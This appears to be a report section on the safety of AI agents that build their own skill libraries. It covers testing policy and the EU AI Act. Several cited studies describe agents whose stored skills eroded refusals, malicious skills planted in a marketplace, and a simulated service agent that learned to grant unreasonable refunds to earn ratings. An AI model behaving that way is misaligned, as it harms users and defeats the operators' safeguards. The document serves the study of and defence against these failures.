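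If skills are a form of culture, useful files should spread among unrelated models, and a file's history should be easier to trace through its edits and copies than through the models that wrote it. Models can already use skill libraries borrowed from other models, but that doesn't show that useful files spread more than useless ones when nobody arranges the transfer.

For scaffolds, the descriptions differ mainly in which side adapts. If a scaffold is like a virus, it should adapt to the new weights when the model changes, whereas if it is a constructed niche, later weights should adapt to it. Both can happen, as in *HarnessForge*, where the final weights and final scaffold worked better together than either did with earlier versions of the other. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, only the scaffold could adapt, so the experiment can't support the claim that scaffolds shape later weights.

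### Where the comparison is only a metaphor

"Inheritance" is already partly a metaphor in niche construction theory. Odling-Smee and Laland concede that ecological inheritance doesn't meet all the usual conditions for biological inheritance, because a pond or a change in the soil doesn't copy itself accurately. They keep the word because it matches how people talk about inheriting property and knowledge. A skill file is closer to strict inheritance in this respect, since a computer can copy it exactly.

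Other parts of the comparison are weaker. Within a single run of Voyager, one agent saves its work in a library and uses it later, as a squirrel might return to a store of nuts, so nothing is inherited. In scaffold search, o1 reads the log of a failed task and proposes a repair, whereas mutations don't occur because an animal needs them. People also choose the benchmark, so a high score reflects what they were looking for and may be poor evidence of which scaffolds would spread without them.

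These biological ideas can be loosely matched to the three views of capability. The extended phenotype, like the weights view, credits an artefact to its builder. Niche construction, like the environment view, gives the environment a role of its own. Odling-Smee and Laland's concept of *niche inheritance*, in which offspring inherit genes and surroundings together as a relationship, resembles the pairing view.

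But an account of how something evolved doesn't show where an ability lies now. *Overextension* makes a related argument that Dawkins's idea can't support the extended mind because the two theories have different structures and aims. Evolutionary theory may explain why beavers build dams and how the dams affect their descendants, but not how much a beaver's current safety from wolves depends on the pond and how much on its ability to swim.

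## What should be tested: the model, or the model with what it has built

Developers test a model for dangerous abilities before they release it. If an agent then spends months writing skills, it may behave differently from the agent they tested, even though its weights are the same. Developers could respond by testing the model more thoroughly before release, with the best available scaffold. Or they could test the model, scaffold and skill library as one system, and retest it as the library grows.

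### Testing the model and testing the system

Testing a model with the best available scaffold gives an estimate of what its weights can do. If the model can't carry out a cyberattack even with excellent tools and instructions, a customer with a worse scaffold probably can't get it to do so either. One test then covers many products, and developers can run it before anyone depends on the model.

But the estimate can easily be too low. Developers want to know the highest value of P(m, e), the success rate of model m in environment e, across every environment someone might build. They can measure P(m, e) only in the environments they have tried, so their highest result is a lower bound on what the model can do. GPT-6 Astra did far worse on ARC-AGI-3 in one scaffold than in another, so a tester who had only the first would have badly underestimated it.

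A system test measures P(m, eₜ), where eₜ is the agent's environment at time t, including every skill it has written. The result describes the agent people use, but it goes out of date as the agent writes more skills. System tests are also expensive. A developer with 10,000 business customers could face 10,000 different skill libraries, many containing private data, and would have to test a sample or leave the testing to the customers.

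Each retest should report gains and losses separately. Zhou and colleagues, in their survey of coding agents, propose separate rates for the cases an agent gains after an update and the cases it loses. Safety retests should do the same, because an agent that starts refusing ten harmful requests and stops refusing eight others looks slightly safer on average, even though it now complies with eight harmful requests it used to refuse. Retests also need scores that the agent can't change, because otherwise its measured gains are unreliable.

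### An agent with a year of stored skills

Suppose an agent has processed a company's invoices for a year and has a library of 300 skills. Some are scripts, some are written procedures, and some record facts about the company's software, such as a department code that the billing system requires. The company could delete the library, replace the model, or copy the library to another agent.

Deleting the library should return the agent to roughly how it worked on its first day. It can work out many of the procedures again, but it would have to rediscover facts such as the department code, and it may never recover some of them because the event that revealed them won't happen again. The agent may also do better on tasks where a stored skill had made it worse.

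Deleting only the bad skills has less predictable results. Zhou and colleagues describe a study in which removing the original harmful skills recovered only part of the lost performance, because later skills had inherited their errors. In another study, an agent copied a malicious skill into new skills, which stayed in the library after the researchers removed the original.

Replacing the model changes how much the library helps, even if the files stay the same. Some models gain far more than others from the same skills, as in SkillsBench, so a new model that outperforms the old one without the library could do worse when both use it. The company could test this by running both models with and without the library.

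Copying one agent's skill library to another may give the second agent new abilities without any training, and the first agent loses nothing. Voyager's library helped AutoGPT complete tasks it had always failed, though Codex's skills did not help Hermes. The second agent also needs access to the same software, since a procedure for approving invoices is useless without an account that has permission to approve them.

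A copied library can carry harmful code too, and the agent that receives it is a poor safeguard. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) hid malicious code in copies of popular GitHub projects and asked six models to turn the projects into tools. The most cautious model refused 7.3% of the time. When prompted to check for safety first, it still refused only 69% of the time. Jiang and colleagues describe a real-world campaign called ClawHavoc, which placed nearly 1,200 malicious skills in a major marketplace, where they stole passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallets.

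The three changes also differ in which earlier test results remain useful.

| Change | Earlier test of the model | Earlier test of the whole system |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the library | Still applies | Only a test from before the library existed still applies |
| Replace the model | Doesn't apply to the new model | No longer applies |
| Copy the library to another agent | Still applies to each agent's model | Still applies to the first agent, but not to the second |

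If developers test only models, they have no reason to test again after a company copies a skill library to a second agent, even though that agent may now be able to do much more.

### How stored experience changes behaviour

Safety depends on what an agent chooses to do as well as on what it can do. In several experiments, stored experience made agents more willing to carry out harmful requests, even though their weights did not change.

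Shao and colleagues had a coding agent, running on Qwen3-Coder-480B, work on ordinary software bugs for three rounds and write down the strategies it had learned. Before it had any stored strategies, the agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. With the strategies in its context window, it refused 54.4%, and the share of requests that produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Telling the agent to treat the strategies only as references raised refusals to 66.9%.

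That experiment can't rule out that a long prompt weakens refusals whatever it contains. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* and found that the content of stored lessons mattered rather than their length. Their agents stored lessons from harmless web and household tasks, then received harmful requests. GPT-4o carried out 37% of the harmful browser requests without lessons, 51% with them, and 38% when extra system instructions of the same length replaced the lessons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 17% to 22% with lessons and stayed at 17% with the extra instructions.

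The researchers think agents become more likely to act because the lessons describe how to finish a task and almost never when to stop. Adding examples of refusals made the agents safer, but it also made them start refusing harmless requests.

Some of the increase came from greater ability. Zhao and colleagues examined household tasks that had turned from safe to unsafe and found that 18% to 39% of the changes, depending on the model, happened mainly because the lessons had corrected the format of the agent's output. Those agents had looked safer than they were because their output was badly formatted. Testing them with a good scaffold would have corrected the format and revealed the problem before release, which is a reason to test the model at its best.

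In *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4-nano and four open models harmful requests, with and without skills that described legitimate procedures. In one example, an agent without skills refuses to microwave a phone. When given general instructions for using appliances, the agent recognizes the danger but still puts the phone in and turns the microwave on.

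Across three benchmarks, the skills raised accuracy on harmless tasks by an average of 10.3 percentage points. The share of harmful requests on which an agent took at least one unsafe action rose by the same amount, and it rose in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Skills written by human experts had a similar effect, so the effect doesn't depend on agents writing the skills.

The table shows how the average depended on what the researchers put in the context window.

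| Added text | Runs with an unsafe action |
|---|---|
| None | 43.1% |
| Unrelated text of the same length as the skills | 39.1% |
| Skills chosen at random from the library | 43.4% |
| Skills that matched the request | 53.4% |

Random skills made almost no difference on average, so a tester who gives an agent a few arbitrary files from its library could conclude that the library is harmless. The test has to let the agent retrieve skills as it normally would.

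The strongest argument for repeated testing is that agents can become less safe as their skills improve. Zhang and colleagues revised each agent's library over 100 rounds, keeping changes that helped with harmless tasks. Performance on those tasks rose by 9.6 points, but the rate of unsafe actions also rose by 4.9 points, though nobody had selected for them. Every final library was less safe than its starting version. Most of these models are small, and frontier models may be less affected, though Claude Sonnet 4.5 also became less safe in Zhao and colleagues' experiments.

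If developers assume that the model will do anything it can, a fall in refusals reveals no new danger. The weights could already produce the harmful code, and a test of the model alone, with refusals set aside, would have shown it. But many products rely on refusals as a safeguard, and testing the model's abilities doesn't establish that the safeguard still works after the agent has stored a year of experience.

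That answer also doesn't cover harm that begins with an ordinary request. Shao and colleagues simulated a customer service agent that saved its past actions and the ratings customers gave it, and tested it with ten requests after every ten rounds. The agent behaved well through round 50. Between rounds 50 and 60 it granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and then treated refunds as a way to get good ratings. At round 60 its safety collapsed. This was a single simulated run, but it shows the weakness of testing on a fixed schedule, since the agent would have passed a test at round 50.

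Ten requests are enough to detect a collapse but not a rare failure. If an agent acts unsafely on 5% of requests, ten independent tests have about a 60% chance (0.95^10) of missing the problem. It takes 59 tests to reduce that chance below 5%.

Skills can also carry harm from one task to the next. In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let agents write skills after unsafe tasks, then cleared everything except the skill library and gave the agents harmless tasks. All 21 combinations of agent and skill-writing method produced unsafe skills, and in 15 of them the harm recurred in the new session. Testing the model without its skill library would miss this, because only the saved skills remained from the unsafe tasks.

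### Reading, versioning and removing skills

Skills have one large safety advantage over weights because people can read them. If a skill tells an agent to skip an approval step, an auditor can find the line, see when it appeared and delete it. Nobody can do the same with a habit spread across billions of weights. A developer can restore an earlier version of the weights, but as Zhou and colleagues point out, this also removes every other change made since.

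Some systems already manage skills much as programmers manage code. *MemSkill* (2026) describes a system that saves its skills after every round of changes and returns to the best earlier version if the new one does worse. According to Zhou and colleagues, Google's Gemini CLI holds the skills it drafts until a user approves them, and GitHub Copilot checks a stored fact against the current code before using it.

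How well these controls work depends on the criterion they use. Performance on harmless tasks improved with all of Zhang and colleagues' final libraries, so a system that rolls back only when performance on those tasks falls would have kept every library.

Reading a file may not reveal the danger either. The skills in that experiment were legitimate procedures, so an auditor would have had no reason to reject them. Shao and colleagues found a similar problem when agents wrote tools for one task and reused them in a second task where security mattered. The second task went wrong in 65.5% of cases on average. In roughly half of these failures the tool was flawed, and in the rest the tool was sound but the agent used it without a necessary check.

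Even a short program can have effects that are hard to see in its code. Shao and colleagues ran an automated search for a better coding workflow, which produced one that makes three attempts and combines them into one answer. With this workflow, refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The combining step tended to choose the most detailed answer, which for a harmful request was often the most harmful one.

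Checking an agent's actions can catch problems that checking its files misses. Zhang and colleagues added a program that reviewed each action before the agent carried it out. With skills and this check, Qwen3-30B took unsafe actions on 44.0% of harmful household requests, down from 86.7%, and on 20.0% of harmful computer tasks, down from 66.2%. It still did better on harmless tasks than it had with neither skills nor the check. Mao and colleagues instead checked each skill when the agent wrote it and again when the agent retrieved it for a later task. This reduced harm in new sessions from 21.3% to 4.0% with almost no loss of usefulness.

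The advantage of readable files shrinks as a library grows. At five minutes per skill, an auditor could read the invoice agent's 300 skills in 25 hours. But skills can interact, and 300 skills make 44,850 possible pairs. Adding one skill can change which of the others the agent uses, so a good skill can go unused. *Skill++* (2026) examined 200 cases in which an agent with a growing library failed to select a skill it needed. In 46% of them, a similar newer skill had taken its place, and in 41.5%, generic or redundant skills had filled the available slots.

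Automated approval doesn't necessarily solve the problem of scale. Zhou and colleagues cite a network in which agents share more than 1.5 million assets. Over 84% of the approved assets passed quality checks with tests that verified nothing of substance.

Keeping the library small is a more promising approach. In SkillFlow, a few well-revised skills worked better than many separate ones, and a mistaken early skill could lower performance for a long time. In *Selm* (2026), expanding a library for spreadsheet tasks from five skills to ten did not improve accuracy. Accuracy rose from 17.5% to 30.0% in the next round, when the system added two skills and marked down four. It later retired three skills that had repeatedly received bad feedback. These results concern performance, but people can also realistically audit a small library.

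### Developer frameworks and the EU AI Act

Developers' rules have mostly focused on the model, with some attention to the system around it. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, called for tests that used the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that rarely refused. The framework also covered agentic systems that substantially advanced what AI could do, and major changes in how the company deployed an existing model. A new scaffold could therefore trigger an assessment without new training, but adding one skill a day to an agent's library might never look like a major change.

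To account for gradual change, an earlier version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from October 2024, required a new full assessment once six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and in methods for drawing out a model's abilities had accumulated. That assessment would cover better scaffolds that Anthropic knew about, but not necessarily what an agent had written on a customer's computers.

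The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has separate rules for models and systems. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and it requires providers to evaluate such models. When an agent writes its own skills, the amount of computing used to train its model stays the same, even if the skills make the agent much more capable.

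For high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, the Act's requirements apply to the whole system. A change after the system reaches the market counts as a "substantial modification" if the provider didn't plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The system then needs a new assessment. The definition doesn't depend on whether the change is in the weights, so building a skill library could qualify.

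An exception covers systems that continue to learn after release. Their changes don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them in the original assessment. A provider could use this exception to set limits on an agent's skills, such as which tools they may call and which data they may store, but it couldn't list in advance the skills the agent would write.
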